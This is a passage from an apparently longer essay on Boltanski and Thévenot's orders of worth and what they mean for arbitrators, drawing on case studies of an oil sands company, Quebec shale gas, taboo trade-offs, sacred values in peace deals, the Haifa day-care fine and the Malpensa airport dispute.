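People can strengthen a compromise by building it into an object or institution that combines things from the different orders. Boltanski and Thévenot's example is the French Conseil économique et social, an advisory council that joins elements of the civic, industrial and even domestic orders. They don't explain why this helps, but one reason may be that the council has seats, rules of procedure and people who work there, which make it harder to undo by argument alone than a phrase such as "workers' rights". Its members may also be able to work together without agreeing on why the council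 includes them all. Boltanski and Thévenot suggest that one can see organisations in general as relatively durable compromises of this kind.

Their 1991 book calls these things composite objects. In a passage quoted in *The moral microfoundations of institutional complexity* (Demers and Gond, 2020), it says an object is composite if nobody would recognise its form once one of its disparate elements had gone. By that standard, a price list with a page about fairness stapled to it is a poor composite object, because either side could tear off the other's page. The day-care centre with children from two districts is a better one, because it would cost too much without the second district, and closing it would leave the districts with nothing to share.

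Oldenhof and colleagues found that public managers had to keep justifying their compromises, both by talking and by adapting their behaviour and material objects. Building a compromise into objects and behaviour stabilised it only temporarily. In *Dealing With Conflicting Values in Policy Experiments*, Oldenhof, Wehrens and Bal (2022) identified compromise as one of six strategies that professionals, citizens and policymakers used when their values clashed in Dutch healthcare. Another was giving priority to one value.

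### An oil company replaces one compromise with another

The best evidence on what strengthens a compromise comes from a study of a Canadian oil sands company. Demers and Gond interviewed 52 employees, managers and executives at its headquarters, an extraction site and a refinery. They coded interviewees' statements about sustainability by the order of worth they invoked, and used company and industry documents to reconstruct how the sustainability policy had changed.

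For many years the company had relied on what Demers and Gond call compensation. Its profits (market) paid for benefits to society (civic) and for large projects that reduced the damage from extraction (green), including a technology for reclaiming tailings ponds, which hold mining waste. The projects were expensive and visible, and staff at all three sites were proud of them.

Then a new chief executive decided to make sustainability part of every unit's daily work. The company began to describe itself as a "trusted steward" of natural resources, which is the language of the domestic order. It also relied on a management system for running operations reliably and efficiently, which belongs to the industrial order. In this second compromise, market, civic and green aims were supposed to coexist, with the domestic or industrial order mediating between them. People's responses depended a good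 deal on where they worked.

| Who | Response to the new compromise | What they pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Most people at the refinery | It already works here | Furnaces, environmental certification, goals in work contracts |
| Most people at headquarters | It is right, though hard to define | The company's values and its past record |
| Some people at headquarters | The management system may not be able to deliver it | Neglected social goals, percentages that were hard to set |
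| Some people at the extraction site | Money still comes first | Earlier environmental projects, which they thought more sincere |

The refinery is in a populated urban area, so its neighbours notice when something goes wrong. A production manager there said that sustainability was as simple as optimising the furnaces and not disturbing the neighbours. An employee at headquarters called it the "sweet spot" where environmental, social and economic aims meet, which leaves open what to do when they conflict. A doubter there wondered how to compare an office that prints less with a project that uses less water, and what percentage to give each.

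An employee at the extraction site said that in practice "it always comes down to dollars", and a manager there dismissed the new policy as "greenwash". This is external criticism of the compromise, because they thought the market order had taken over and the talk of stewardship concealed this. The question about percentages is internal criticism, because the manager who asked it accepted the aim but doubted the measure. A better management system might have satisfied that manager, but no percentage would have satisfied the critics at the extraction site.

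Demers and Gond conclude that a compromise's durability depends on how it combines the orders and gives them material form. The interviews fit this conclusion, since the new policy was most secure where people could point to something concrete. But the compromise at the refinery may also have held because people had to give up very little. A well-tuned furnace both saves money and spares the neighbours, whereas extracting oil cheaply often conflicts with protecting the land.

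It is also uncertain how well the old compromise worked, because people described it after the company had replaced it, and some could compare it with a disappointing successor. The study can show only that staff accepted a compromise. An executive mentioned conflicts with environmental groups and First Nations, but the researchers interviewed neither, and those groups could have rejected an arrangement that everyone at the refinery liked.

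The same policy was therefore stable in one building but not in another. Gond, Leca and colleagues (2025), in *An Economies-of-Worth Perspective on Strategy as Practice*, list localisation among the ways organisations can deal with such pluralism, alongside giving it material form. An arbiter might do better with several local agreements than with one formula for all the parties, at least where they don't have to share something like a furnace.

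### Shale gas in Quebec

Gond, Barin-Cruz and colleagues (2016), in *To Frack or Not to Frack?*, studied a much larger dispute, over whether companies should explore for shale gas in Quebec. To extract the gas, a company pumps water, sand and chemicals into the rock at high pressure (fracking). The provincial government and the industry wanted to go ahead. Quebec could also issue permits for gas beneath land it did not own, so a company might drill under people's homes against their will. Nevertheless, the dispute ended in a de facto moratorium.

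The researchers searched newspapers from March 2010 to December 2011 and found 2,266 articles that mentioned shale gas, of which 196 were mainly about extraction in Quebec. They identified 640 justifications in those 196 articles and counted 900 uses of the orders, or about 1.4 per justification. Civic arguments made up 42% of the uses, green ones 19%, industrial ones 17% and market ones 12%. The researchers also interviewed 12 people who had taken part in the dispute or watched it closely. Another nine refused to meet them.

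Under pressure to evaluate the technology, the government referred the issue to the BAPE, Quebec's office for public hearings on the environment. The mandate covered the conditions for developing the industry and explicitly excluded a moratorium, and the government kept sceptical experts off the committee. Interviewees recalled that citizens and environmental groups at the hearings had to wait until the industry's experts had spoken for hours. Even in a courteous hearing, an arbiter with this mandate could not have considered the moratorium that one side was asking for.

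The opponents used the hearings anyway. They had recruited mayors, artists and opposition parties, and a collective of more than 100 academics supplied them with evidence. By January 2011, the natural resources ministry had found leaks in 19 of the 31 wells it had inspected. In February, the BAPE reported that nobody yet had enough information to judge the industry's impact. The government promised to follow the BAPE's recommendations and ordered a strategic environmental assessment, which in practice stopped exploration.

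The two sides converged on a largely industrial test, based on what the studies show, and postponed the result. This was hardly a compromise between jobs, clean water and residents' right to be heard, but it had one advantage of a compromise, because people could support the delay for different reasons. The government could say it was being careful, and the opponents had stopped the drilling.

Gond and colleagues attribute the outcome to how power and justification affected each other. The industry first used its legal and economic resources to start drilling before any lengthy hearings, which made it hard for its representatives to speak credibly for the common good. They left that task to the government, and later to Lucien Bouchard, a former premier of Quebec. One interviewee thought hiring him was a clever move but "not enough and far too late". The opponents' wide alliance gave them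 speakers who were credible in several orders. By insisting that the BAPE do its job, they also helped turn a body with a narrow mandate into an obstacle for the government.

This account explains well how the argument developed, but much of the outcome could have a simpler explanation. Inspectors found leaks in more than half of the wells they checked, which would have hurt the industry whoever was speaking for it. Chailleux (2019), in *Strategic ignorance and politics of time*, explains shale gas policy in Quebec and France mainly by the political uses of expert knowledge.

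Comparison with other places also makes it hard to credit the protests alone. Chateauraynaud and Zittoun (2014), in *The future they want*, report that governments' responses to shale gas did not directly follow the level of protest. New York State adopted a moratorium in 2010 without intense protest, while Germany, with its strong Green Party, had not banned fracking when they wrote. They also argue that technical criticism usually helps a project's supporters, who can answer objections one by one and keep the basic plan. In Quebec, technical criticism helped to stop the project, perhaps because nobody knew enough to answer it.

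The shale gas settlements in Quebec and France resolved only what their wording covered. *The Struggle for a Legitimate Expertise on the Shale Gas Controversy* reports that Quebec's assessment found weak prospects for shale gas. But because the controversy had been only about shale gas, companies could still use fracking to extract shale oil. France banned fracking itself. The ban survived a change of government in 2012, as Chateauraynaud and Zittoun note, but according to *Bedrock Hydrocarbon Controversies in France and Quebec*, supporters of gas extraction there turned to coalbed methane. Opponents had won on shale gas in both places but soon had another fuel to argue about. An arbiter drafting a settlement would need to ask whether a party objects to the resource, the technique or drilling in general, because the same conflict can return over a different fuel.

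### What the lasting settlements had in common

Some disputes end in a lasting result without any compromise. In 2012, Quebec's government planned a large increase in university tuition fees, on the principle that users should pay their "fair share". Students walked out, and people argued over whether to call this a strike, which is a collective action, or a boycott, in which customers refuse to buy. Dionne, Mailhot and Langley (2019), in *Modeling the evaluation process in a public controversy*, treat the conflict as a competition between orders of worth. The students largely won. Robbins-Kanter and Troup (2018), in *Social Movement Success as a Political Process*, report that Quebec's fees remained among the lowest in North America, and seek the explanation in the political events of 2012. The lasting low fees are not evidence that the two sides reached a compromise both could accept.

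Conversely, a settlement can fail even after the argument calms down. Demers and Gond mention a 2011 study by Patriotta, Gond and Schultz of a company that tried to renegotiate the legitimacy of nuclear energy in Germany after an incident at one of its power plants. *Legitimacy tests*, a theoretical article about such episodes, proposes that the accounts people give become more complex as a dispute goes on, and that this can reduce the initial polarisation. That is plausible, and Finnish activists similarly won allies by adding market and industrial reasons to their civic ones. But less polarisation is only a short-term result. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, so whatever the company gained did not save nuclear energy there.

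The more secure of the actual compromises, at the refinery and in the oil company's earlier environmental projects, relied on equipment or routines that served two or more orders through the same activity. Where the new compromise was weakest, people had only a mission statement, a promise of good stewardship or a management system whose measures they did not trust. This agrees with the theory, and an arbiter can reasonably ask of any draft settlement what would remain in place if the parties lost their goodwill toward each other.

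The evidence for that pattern is thin, though. It rests on a few cases, and the researchers chose them after the event. Gond and colleagues picked Quebec because its outcome was unusual, and Demers and Gond studied one company because its industry was so controversial. Neither study has a comparison group. We don't know how many compromises had a well-designed composite object and collapsed anyway, or how many lasted for decades on a handshake. To find out, researchers would have to collect settlements on the day the parties signed them, record which ones had such an object, and see which were still in force some years later. They would also need to allow for how hard each conflict was to begin with, since the refinery shows how easily an easy problem can pass for a good solution. (Whether a compromise that lasts is also morally acceptable is a separate question.)

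Composite objects can also change the agreements they are supposed to protect. Accounting is a common choice because accounts can present money and other goals together. *Accounting Values, Controversies, and Compromises in Tests of Worth* (2017) uses disputes at a welfare agency and a government-owned water utility to show how accounting can hold a compromise together. But Mailhot, Michaud and Tello-Rozas, in *When the Means Modify the Ends*, studied a nonprofit that hired consultants to help it develop a tool for measuring its impact and demonstrating the value of its work. The researchers use the case to explain how nonprofits may change what they value and even their basic purpose.

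The day-care settlement could go the same way. Suppose the city and the parents agree to publish a yearly report on the cost per child and on fair access for the two districts. Because cost is easier to count than access, after a few years the report may consist mostly of costs, and the council may decide the centre's future on that basis, although nobody agreed that money should come first. The parties could guard against this by giving either side the right to reopen the choice of measures, even when the figures are correct.

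## What happens when a claim is answered in the wrong terms?

Money can take over a settlement slowly, as it might with the yearly report on the day-care centre, but an offer of money can also make a dispute worse at once. Suppose the city offers each family 2,000 euros to drop its complaint about unequal treatment. Some parents would accept, but others would be angrier than before, because the city would be treating equality as something it can buy from them. Psychologists and economists have studied such reactions in experiments on people, but they used their own categories instead of the orders of worth, so we must partly infer what their results mean for an arbiter.

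### Why some prices offend

Fiske and Tetlock (1997) argue in *Taboo Trade-offs* that some comparisons are offensive, rather than simply hard to make, because making them damages the thing compared. They call an explicit comparison or transaction of this kind a taboo trade-off. For example, someone who works out what a friendship is worth in salary has already stopped behaving like a friend, whatever the figure.

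Their explanation starts from four models that people use to organise relationships. In communal sharing, members of a group take what they need and nobody keeps accounts. Authority ranking puts people in order but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Equality matching keeps a balance of like for like, such as turns in a car pool. Market pricing uses ratios, so people can weigh any mixture of goods against any other. The models differ in how much arithmetic they permit, and people take offence when somebody applies more than the relationship allows.

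For example, a woman who wants to join a car pool with four members offers to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth, because she has a Mercedes. People make similar calculations when they choose a car, but in a car pool one turn equals another, so the offer seems gauche. It would be much worse for a mother to charge her sick child $30 an hour for nursing, payable with interest when the child turns 21. Fiske and Tetlock predict the most outrage when people apply market pricing to communal relationships, and much less when they do the reverse. For instance, it's wrong to sell a birthday present that a friend gave you, though it's fine to buy one for a friend.

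What counts as an insult also depends on the place. In much of rural Burkina Faso, neighbours help thresh grain or build a house in return for food or beer, and for similar help later. An offer of wages would insult them, although the same people work for wages when they migrate. An arbiter therefore can't tell whether an offer of money will offend just from what the money is for.

Making the comparison explicit is what offends people, so those in authority can often avoid giving offence by describing the decision differently. Fiske and Tetlock list several tactics, such as blurring the trade-off, passing the decision to somebody else or putting it off. They say that committees allocating organs for transplant quite often consider patients' status, but could not admit it in public. They think that explaining the trade-off openly and honestly is probably the least effective way to keep the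 peace. This is awkward for an arbitrator who has to give reasons, since the most misleading explanation may provoke the least anger.

A gentler description can also change what people accept later. In an experiment reported on a conference poster, Hagerty (2018) asked some participants to consider a transaction that offset an organ donor's costs and others to consider a donation without money. The first group then rated an ordinary market in organs as more acceptable than the second group did (4.34 against 3.75 on average). The result only just reached statistical significance, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that describing a payment as covering expenses may make people more accepting of organ sales.

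*Taboo Trade-offs* is mainly a theory, supported by pilot data. Experiments testing such ideas, including Tetlock's, mostly used North American students and imaginary cases. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) write in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* that students tended to react with outrage when asked to trade a sacred value for a material reward, but could accept trading one sacred value for another. The students also gave way fairly easily, and some researchers concluded that such values were only "pseudosacred" and that a high enough offer would overcome them.

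### Peace deals with money added

Ginges and colleagues tested this conclusion on people who had much more at stake. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All opposed the compromises in question, but some ruled them out however great the benefit to their people. The researchers call this group moral absolutists. They made up 46% of the settlers (on giving up land), 54% of the students (on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return) and around 80% of the refugees (on the right of return).

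Each participant read one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. A third of them saw only the painful concession, a third saw the same deal with an added benefit, and a third saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side.

| Participants | Painful concession | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises |
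| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up its claimed sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up the right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the right of return, without admitting refugees | Peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the land |
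| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its claimed sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | Peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return |

Among students and settlers who were not absolutists, the added benefit reduced both anger and support for violent opposition, as an economist would expect. Among absolutists in all three groups, it had the opposite effect. The money came from Israel in the students' deals and from outside powers in the others, so the absolutists can't have been offended only by the idea of taking an enemy's money. Two of the deals added no money, just a more attractive description of peace.

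The symbolic concessions worked better. They cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students by about 48%, and the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by 75%. Absolutist refugees had 48% lower odds of saying they would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. The concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so people seem to have valued the acknowledgement for its own sake.

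Two men whom the researchers interviewed in 2006 were willing to bargain, but only after an acknowledgement from the other side. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that Israel should apologise for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, and that negotiations over the right of return could follow. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. An arbiter who began by offering money would have taken the steps in the wrong order.

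The experiments measured what people said about imaginary deals, and some of the answers about violence were predictions of how their own side would react. No one has shown that adding money to a real treaty caused an attack. Still, later studies have mostly supported the finding. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, 2012) lists seven papers from 2007 to 2011 that report incentives backfiring. Atran's 2018 essay, published by the Library of Social Science, adds Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians to the populations in which offers can backfire. *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* (Sheikh, Ginges and Atran) reports further studies with Palestinians. But most of this work comes from one circle of collaborators, and a replication by outside researchers would strengthen the evidence more than a study of another population.

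### A fine for late parents

A price can also weaken an obligation that isn't sacred. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini counted how often parents were late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa in the first half of 1998. When a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (just under $3) per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, the centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason.

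Before the fine, these six centres averaged 8 late arrivals each per week. The number rose to about 16 while the fine was in force and about 19 in the four weeks after it ended. In the four centres that never had a fine, late arrivals fell from 10 to about 8.

One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not abuse, and that the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The size of the fine may have encouraged this, since baby-sitters in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, and a parent who came half an hour late paid roughly that rate. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add that once people see something as a commodity, they continue to see it that way.

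Gneezy and Rustichini also give an explanation that assumes parents are entirely selfish. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared that the centre would expel a child if they were late too often. The fine showed them that the worst penalty was small, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation, though many people who retell the story mention only the first. The difference matters to an arbiter because if parents began to treat lateness as a purchase, the mistake was to set a price at all, whereas if they learned how mild the centre was, a harsher penalty might have worked.

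The evidence since then is mixed. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres and again found that lateness rose under the fine. This time it rose significantly further after the fine ended, and it rose most among families who had often been late before the fine. But people surveyed online about the same situation said a fine would make them late less often. The surveys cast doubt on the result but don't refute it, because people may not predict well how they would behave at the end of a working day.

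A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that people treat the fine as a purchase. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid participants in advance for a task. Those who did not do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Fines payable to the partner did not change average performance, because they made cooperative participants less likely to do the task, while the cost made selfish ones more likely to do it. When the fine went to the experimenter, cooperative participants became more reliable. Participants apparently saw paying the partner as buying permission and paying the experimenter as a punishment.

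The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine had more success with a real fine. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) found in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pick-ups from its 32 after-school centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, the first year of the fine. The town had consulted parents while designing the fine, which increased with the length of the delay and the parents' income. In extreme cases, the town could exclude the child. Officials justified the fine as a matter of respect for the staff, and the mayor told the council about a parent who had been seen shopping before collecting a child an hour late without apologising. This explanation was honest, since lateness had cost the town only about 9,000 euros in 2012, out of a budget of 127 million.

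Asnières introduced all these features together, so nobody can say which reduced lateness. The threat of exclusion alone might have done it, because parents then knew they could face worse than a fine. Lateness was also already rare, at about 0.6% of pick-ups, compared with nearly 5% in Haifa. Still, the case shows that a payment need not replace an obligation if people understand it as a sign that the obligation matters.

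### From these experiments to orders of worth

None of these studies sorted claims by order of worth, and their categories don't match the orders. Fiske and Tetlock's market pricing includes calculations of efficiency in a bureaucracy, which Boltanski and Thévenot would call industrial. Communal sharing covers family love, socialism and the Green movement's concern for other species, which belong to the domestic, civic and green orders respectively. Two parties could therefore disagree about which order applies while using the same relational model, and Fiske and Tetlock expect comparisons within a single model to cause less offence.

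What carries over best is a narrow warning. If someone refuses a concession on principle, a material benefit may make the refusal firmer. The experiments say almost nothing about an arbiter who answers a domestic claim with statistics, or an inspired one with rules of procedure. They also did not test mere rewording. The absolutists reacted to an offer that came with a demand for sacrifice, and an arbiter who restates a complaint about equality as one about cost, without asking anybody to give anything up, might only annoy people. (Whether language models tend to make that substitution is a separate question, discussed below.)

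Talking about money is not an insult in itself. Speakers in the Finnish globalisation debate often raised civic and market considerations together, and the residents of Viherlaakso defended their library as cheap to run.

### When the parties want the money

More than half of the settlers did not rule out giving up land for a large enough benefit, and added benefits reduced opposition among people like them. An arbiter who assumed the whole community held the land sacred would withhold an offer that might have helped.

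Payment can even settle matters that nobody would put a price on. Fiske and Tetlock mention pastoral societies in which people are reluctant to treat cattle as a commodity but give them as compensation for homicide. The payment restores a balance between the two sides without setting a price on the dead person. Nobody can buy a spouse's love, but people accept that the end of a marriage can create a claim to property or alimony. A couple who agree on a sum can stop arguing about who gave up more for whom. Many lawsuits also end with a payment and no admission of fault, which appeals to some claimants partly because they can stop arguing about fault.

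Such payments are for something that has already happened. Setting a price for future breaches is riskier, as the behavior of the parents who arrived late in Haifa suggests. *Compensation and Incentives to Breach*, a working paper from the Free University of Berlin, reports an experiment in which compensation for breach made people more willing to leave a partner for a more profitable deal. An arbitrator who writes a penalty into a settlement should therefore say whether paying it makes the breach acceptable.

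An arbiter can find out which kind of party it is dealing with by adapting the question that Ginges and colleagues used to identify absolutists. It can ask each side, in private and before anyone names a figure, whether any benefit could justify the concession. If the day-care parents say yes, the city can make its offer. If they say no, the city might first acknowledge that the closure treats their neighbourhood unequally, and only then offer to pay for transport to another centre as part of correcting the inequality.

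## What does the classification leave out?

Asking the day-care parents whether any benefit could justify the closure helps only if they can say what they would lose. One mother may care most about the walk to the day-care. Her son greets the same dogs every morning, and she has talked to the same neighbour for years. She would sound odd telling a city council that this walk is a general good, and the walk has no obvious place among the orders of worth.

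### A road beside Malpensa airport

Such attachments are one reason for the theory's main extension, the regimes of engagement. A regime of engagement is a way of relying on one's surroundings to gain some kind of assurance. In *Enlarging Conceptions of Testing Moments and Critical Theory*, Thévenot compares this extension with Boltanski's later work. The orders of worth cover only one of the four regimes, public justification. The table applies all four to the invented day-care dispute.

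| Regime of engagement | What it gives a person | What the person relies on | Day-care example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public justification | A position that serves a common good | Categories and evidence that strangers accept | Equal treatment of neighbourhoods |
| Plan | The ability to carry out a project | Things that do their job | A centre that opens before work starts |
| Familiarity | Ease | Personal habits and landmarks | The walk, the dogs and the gate |
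| Exploration | The excitement of discovery | New and surprising things | A child's first go with clay |

People can have doubts in any regime, but they don't always express them as criticism. Someone whose familiar surroundings change may start adjusting by trial and error, without putting anything into words. By the time of a hearing, that person may have suffered a real loss but have no argument to offer.

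Thévenot thinks that one regime can oppress another. Organisations increasingly expect people to make choices, sign contracts and give informed consent, all of which belong to the regime of the plan. He thinks this pressure can damage familiar attachments badly enough to humiliate people. In Pasternak's *Doctor Zhivago*, food and firewood become "the provision and fuel question" under the new government, which illustrates the gap between official and familiar language. Personal attachments can also threaten the common good, as when a mayor looks after friends.

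In *From Public Participation to Place-Based Resistance* (2017), the sociologist Laura Centemeri examines what happens to attachments in environmental conflicts. She follows four decades of opposition to the expansion of Malpensa airport, near Milan, using ten interviews, official documents, campaign material and 300 press articles. She distinguishes universal ways of valuing a place, which any stranger can check, from "emplaced" ones, which depend on being there and sensing it. Between them are local ways, which make sense within a community that shares some experience.

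In the 1970s, experts close to left-wing parties worked with residents and workers to turn their own experience of health into evidence. By the 1990s, opponents of the expansion mainly argued that it was illegal, because nobody had formally assessed its environmental impact, and that it would damage health and the environment. Specialists now taught residents how the procedure worked. Personal experience counted only if somebody could tie it to a provable health problem or environmental damage.

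In 2008, the airport's operator, SEA, announced plans for a third runway. A new group called Viva via Gaggio ("Hurrah for Gaggio Road") organised the opposition around a country road through a heath where people walked, jogged and cycled. European law lists heaths as valuable habitats, but this one had no official protection. The group invited people on walks, shared photographs, poems and songs, and described the road as "one of the family". It also argued in the officials' terms, presenting the heath as local heritage and a home for biodiversity, and coordinated a campaign that sent the environment ministry more than 2,000 objections.

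The two ways of speaking lead to different views of compensation. Supporters of the earlier expansion had offered green corridors and new woodland to make up for the loss. This offer makes sense if the heath matters for its biodiversity, because someone can try to create as much elsewhere. But planting trees in another valley doesn't give people back the particular road they love. *Reframing problems of incommensurability in environmental conflicts through pragmatic sociology* traces such deadlocks to tensions between people's ways of engaging with their surroundings, and argues that some "languages of valuation" carry more power than others.

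The case shows that people can communicate an attachment without first turning it into a general principle. It doesn't show that the walks stopped a runway, because SEA withdrew its plan in 2014 mainly for budgetary reasons.

The orders require a justification more general than love of a place, and with good reason. One argument for the third runway was that it would spread the noise more evenly. A family under the existing flight path may be as attached to its garden as the walkers are to their road, and the strength of either attachment can't settle where the planes should go.

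An arbiter should therefore treat an attachment as a loss that somebody would suffer, and record it in that person's words. Classifying the road as "green" would invite an offer of trees, which wouldn't make up for the loss. The arbiter can visit or ask for photographs, and ask what any replacement would have to preserve. It shouldn't count awkward wording against the claim, since the mother at the gate may lack the right words without the songs, websites and years of practice that the Gaggio campaigners had.

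### When people simply want something

Many people in disputes do not appeal to a common good. A Helsinki resident wrote to the city's planners that their family would move somewhere greener if all the proposed changes went ahead. *Engagements, grammars, and the public* (Eranti, 2018) quotes the letter as an example of a claim with no public justification.

Thévenot puts such claims in a "grammar of individuals in a liberal public". A grammar here is a set of shared rules for voicing and settling differences. In this one, people state their interests as preferences that anyone might choose, and they settle disagreements by bargaining. They have less room to criticize each other than in public justification, because nobody has to show that a preference is correct.

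Somebody who opposes new flats to protect their view is stating a personal interest. They aren't arguing that the land should go to the highest bidder, so the claim doesn't fit the market order. Eranti warns that treating every interest as a hidden appeal to the common good comes close to sloppy psychologising, because a researcher has only the letter and can't know what its writer was thinking.

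Thévenot treats public justification as both the most general and the most public way of arguing, which ranks interests below it on both counts. Eranti objects that people often state their interests in public, and that these can be as legitimate as principles. In a referendum, for example, every vote counts whatever the reason for it. The result represents the public will because it adds up what individuals want, whereas the civic order puts the collective interest above private wishes.

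In this grammar, people can dispute who is entitled to speak for whom. Residents of Haaga, a Helsinki neighbourhood, wrote to the planners as if "the people of Haaga" unanimously opposed new housing in a nearby forest, though most people there had taken no part in any discussion. Anyone who lived there and agreed could join this "people", so it could not include dissenters.

Eranti shows convincingly that people argue this way, but the evidence that others accept such arguments is weaker. Helsinki's planning officials value personal comments because they show how a change would affect somebody's life, which makes the comments useful information but not reasons for a decision. Legitimacy also depends on the speaker. Eranti notes that a resident may admit to caring only about a backyard, but a politician can hardly do so. The comparison of France with California found that in France such an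 admission carries little weight from anyone.

Interests are useful to an arbiter because people can trade them. If one neighbour wants quiet mornings and another wants to park a van, they may reach a deal without agreeing on any principle. The arbiter should check whom each speaker represents and look for affected people who haven't spoken. It should also keep interests separate from claims of right, because a preference score measures how much somebody wants a parking space, not whether a city has treated two neighbourhoods equally. This limit matters for the tests of AI mediators discussed below.

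### Who controls the tests

The Frankfurt School philosopher Axel Honneth objects that the orders are all meritocratic. They describe the esteem people earn by being productive, famous, trusted and so on. But people also expect love and respect, which they shouldn't have to earn. Honneth raised this, among other objections, in a 2008 conversation with Boltanski, published in English in *Sociology of Critique or Critical Theory?* (Boltanski, Honneth and Celikates, 2014).

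Suppose a tenant complains that a housing officer talked to her like a child. No test of her worth is relevant, because she would deserve respect even if she had lost every argument about the rent. Defenders of the theory can reply that it already assumes common humanity, and that people can demand equal rights within the civic order. Both points are fair, but common humanity limits how the orders may rank people and doesn't tell an arbiter how to handle a complaint of contempt. Boltanski agreed with Honneth's criticism. He said he had written a book about love straight after *On Justification* so that readers would not mistake the orders for a complete description of social life.

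Honneth also raised the possibility that some people have fewer chances than others to use their critical abilities. Boltanski called this a serious problem, but by then he was interested in who gets to define the situation everyone is arguing about. He was developing the answer he later published in *On Critique* (2009; English translation 2011), which distinguishes three kinds of test.

In a truth test, an institution confirms what something is, often by ceremony or repetition ("this is a seminar"). A reality test checks a particular claim against the accepted standards, as when someone who claims to know how to use a computer has to use one. An existential test starts from an experience that the accepted definitions leave out. Boltanski's wife once belonged to a Maoist group in which women always did the cooking and put up the posters. At first, a woman in the group could object only "as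 a Maoist". After the women met to discuss the problem, she could also speak "as a woman".

Honneth read the story differently. He thought the women may have been invoking a principle the group already accepted, presumably equality, and showing that it applied to the cooking. The disagreement matters because an arbiter can handle Honneth's version as internal criticism, using the group's own standards. If Boltanski is right, those standards left the problem out, and an arbiter who applied them fairly would still have missed it.

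The Malpensa airport dispute shows how much depends on who controls the tests. In the early years, a regional committee discussed a "reasonable" expansion but never considered having no airport. The region then approved a plan that capped traffic at 12 million passengers a year, but in 1999 the airport handled 17 million. By then, opponents had obtained the formal environmental assessment they had demanded, and in November the environment minister closed it with a negative verdict. In December, Prime Minister Massimo D'Alema issued a special decree that allowed further expansion anyway.

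The opponents won a reality test, but it changed very little because somebody else could decide whether the result counted. Boltanski describes a similar asymmetry among powerful people, who tell him they could have achieved nothing by following the rules strictly, yet think everyone else needs rules. But this kind of control is rarely complete. In Quebec, the government excluded a moratorium from the mandate of the shale gas hearings, but ended up with one in practice.

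The argument about power can be taken too far. Boltanski had worked for the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, and came to reject the idea that social scientists see the truth while ordinary people remain deluded. He recalls that in Bourdieu's circle, a colleague might dismiss what you said as a product of your class background. An arbiter would make the same mistake if it assumed that a tenant's satisfaction with a settlement must result from domination, and overruled her for that reason.

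Thévenot objects that *On Critique* looks for domination mainly in official definitions. Someone who knows another person's habits intimately can use that knowledge to care for them or control them without involving any institution. Targets can also be a means of domination, because when a policy comes with its own measure of success, critics who care about something else may appear to have received an answer already.

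These arguments give an arbiter reasons not to treat silence as consent. A party may lack the words, think the outcome is already fixed, or ask only for what seems possible. Boltanski's example is a waiter who resents a colleague's extra time off but not being a waiter instead of a professor. Silence doesn't prove a hidden grievance either, so the arbiter can first give people in the same position time to talk among themselves, as the Maoist women did, and then ask each party what it would request if every option were open. It should also tell everyone which remedies its mandate excludes and who excluded them.

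### How many orders are there?

Boltanski and Thévenot's method could easily have missed a principle that mattered in ordinary life but had no famous book or office handbook behind it. Honneth's other objection is that they assumed classic political philosophers had already formulated every possible principle of justification. He would instead reconstruct the principles from the history of modern societies. An ethnologist friend made a related point when she told Boltanski that his sociology would work only inside the Paris ring road. Boltanski partly agreed, but her remark exaggerates, since researchers found most of the orders in California and Finland too.

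Health is plausibly one of the orders the classification leaves out. In *When digital health meets digital capitalism* (2018), the philosopher Tamar Sharon studied how technology companies justify their move into medicine and identified a "vitalist" order whose highest principle is health. A Dutch study of contact-tracing apps, *Beyond privacy vs. health*, also counts vitality among the new orders.

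*From hostile worlds to multiple spheres* (Sharon, 2021) explains why the list of orders can grow without becoming endless. People use orders to persuade others, who have to recognise an order for it to work, and this limits the number at any given time. But the argument doesn't establish whether the right number today is eight, nine or fifteen.

Many of the statements Sharon quotes fit the older orders quite well. Apple executives' talk of "democratizing" medical data is civic, and the offer of better ways to manage data from Verily, a health company owned by Google's parent, is industrial. Sharon assigns talk of "disruption" to the project order, although another reader might hear the nonconformity of the inspired order. Most of this material consists of interviews and publicity, so it shows which reasons companies think will sound good in public, some of which doctors and scientists repeat.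 It contains few disputes in which somebody challenged a claim about health and the speaker had to defend it.

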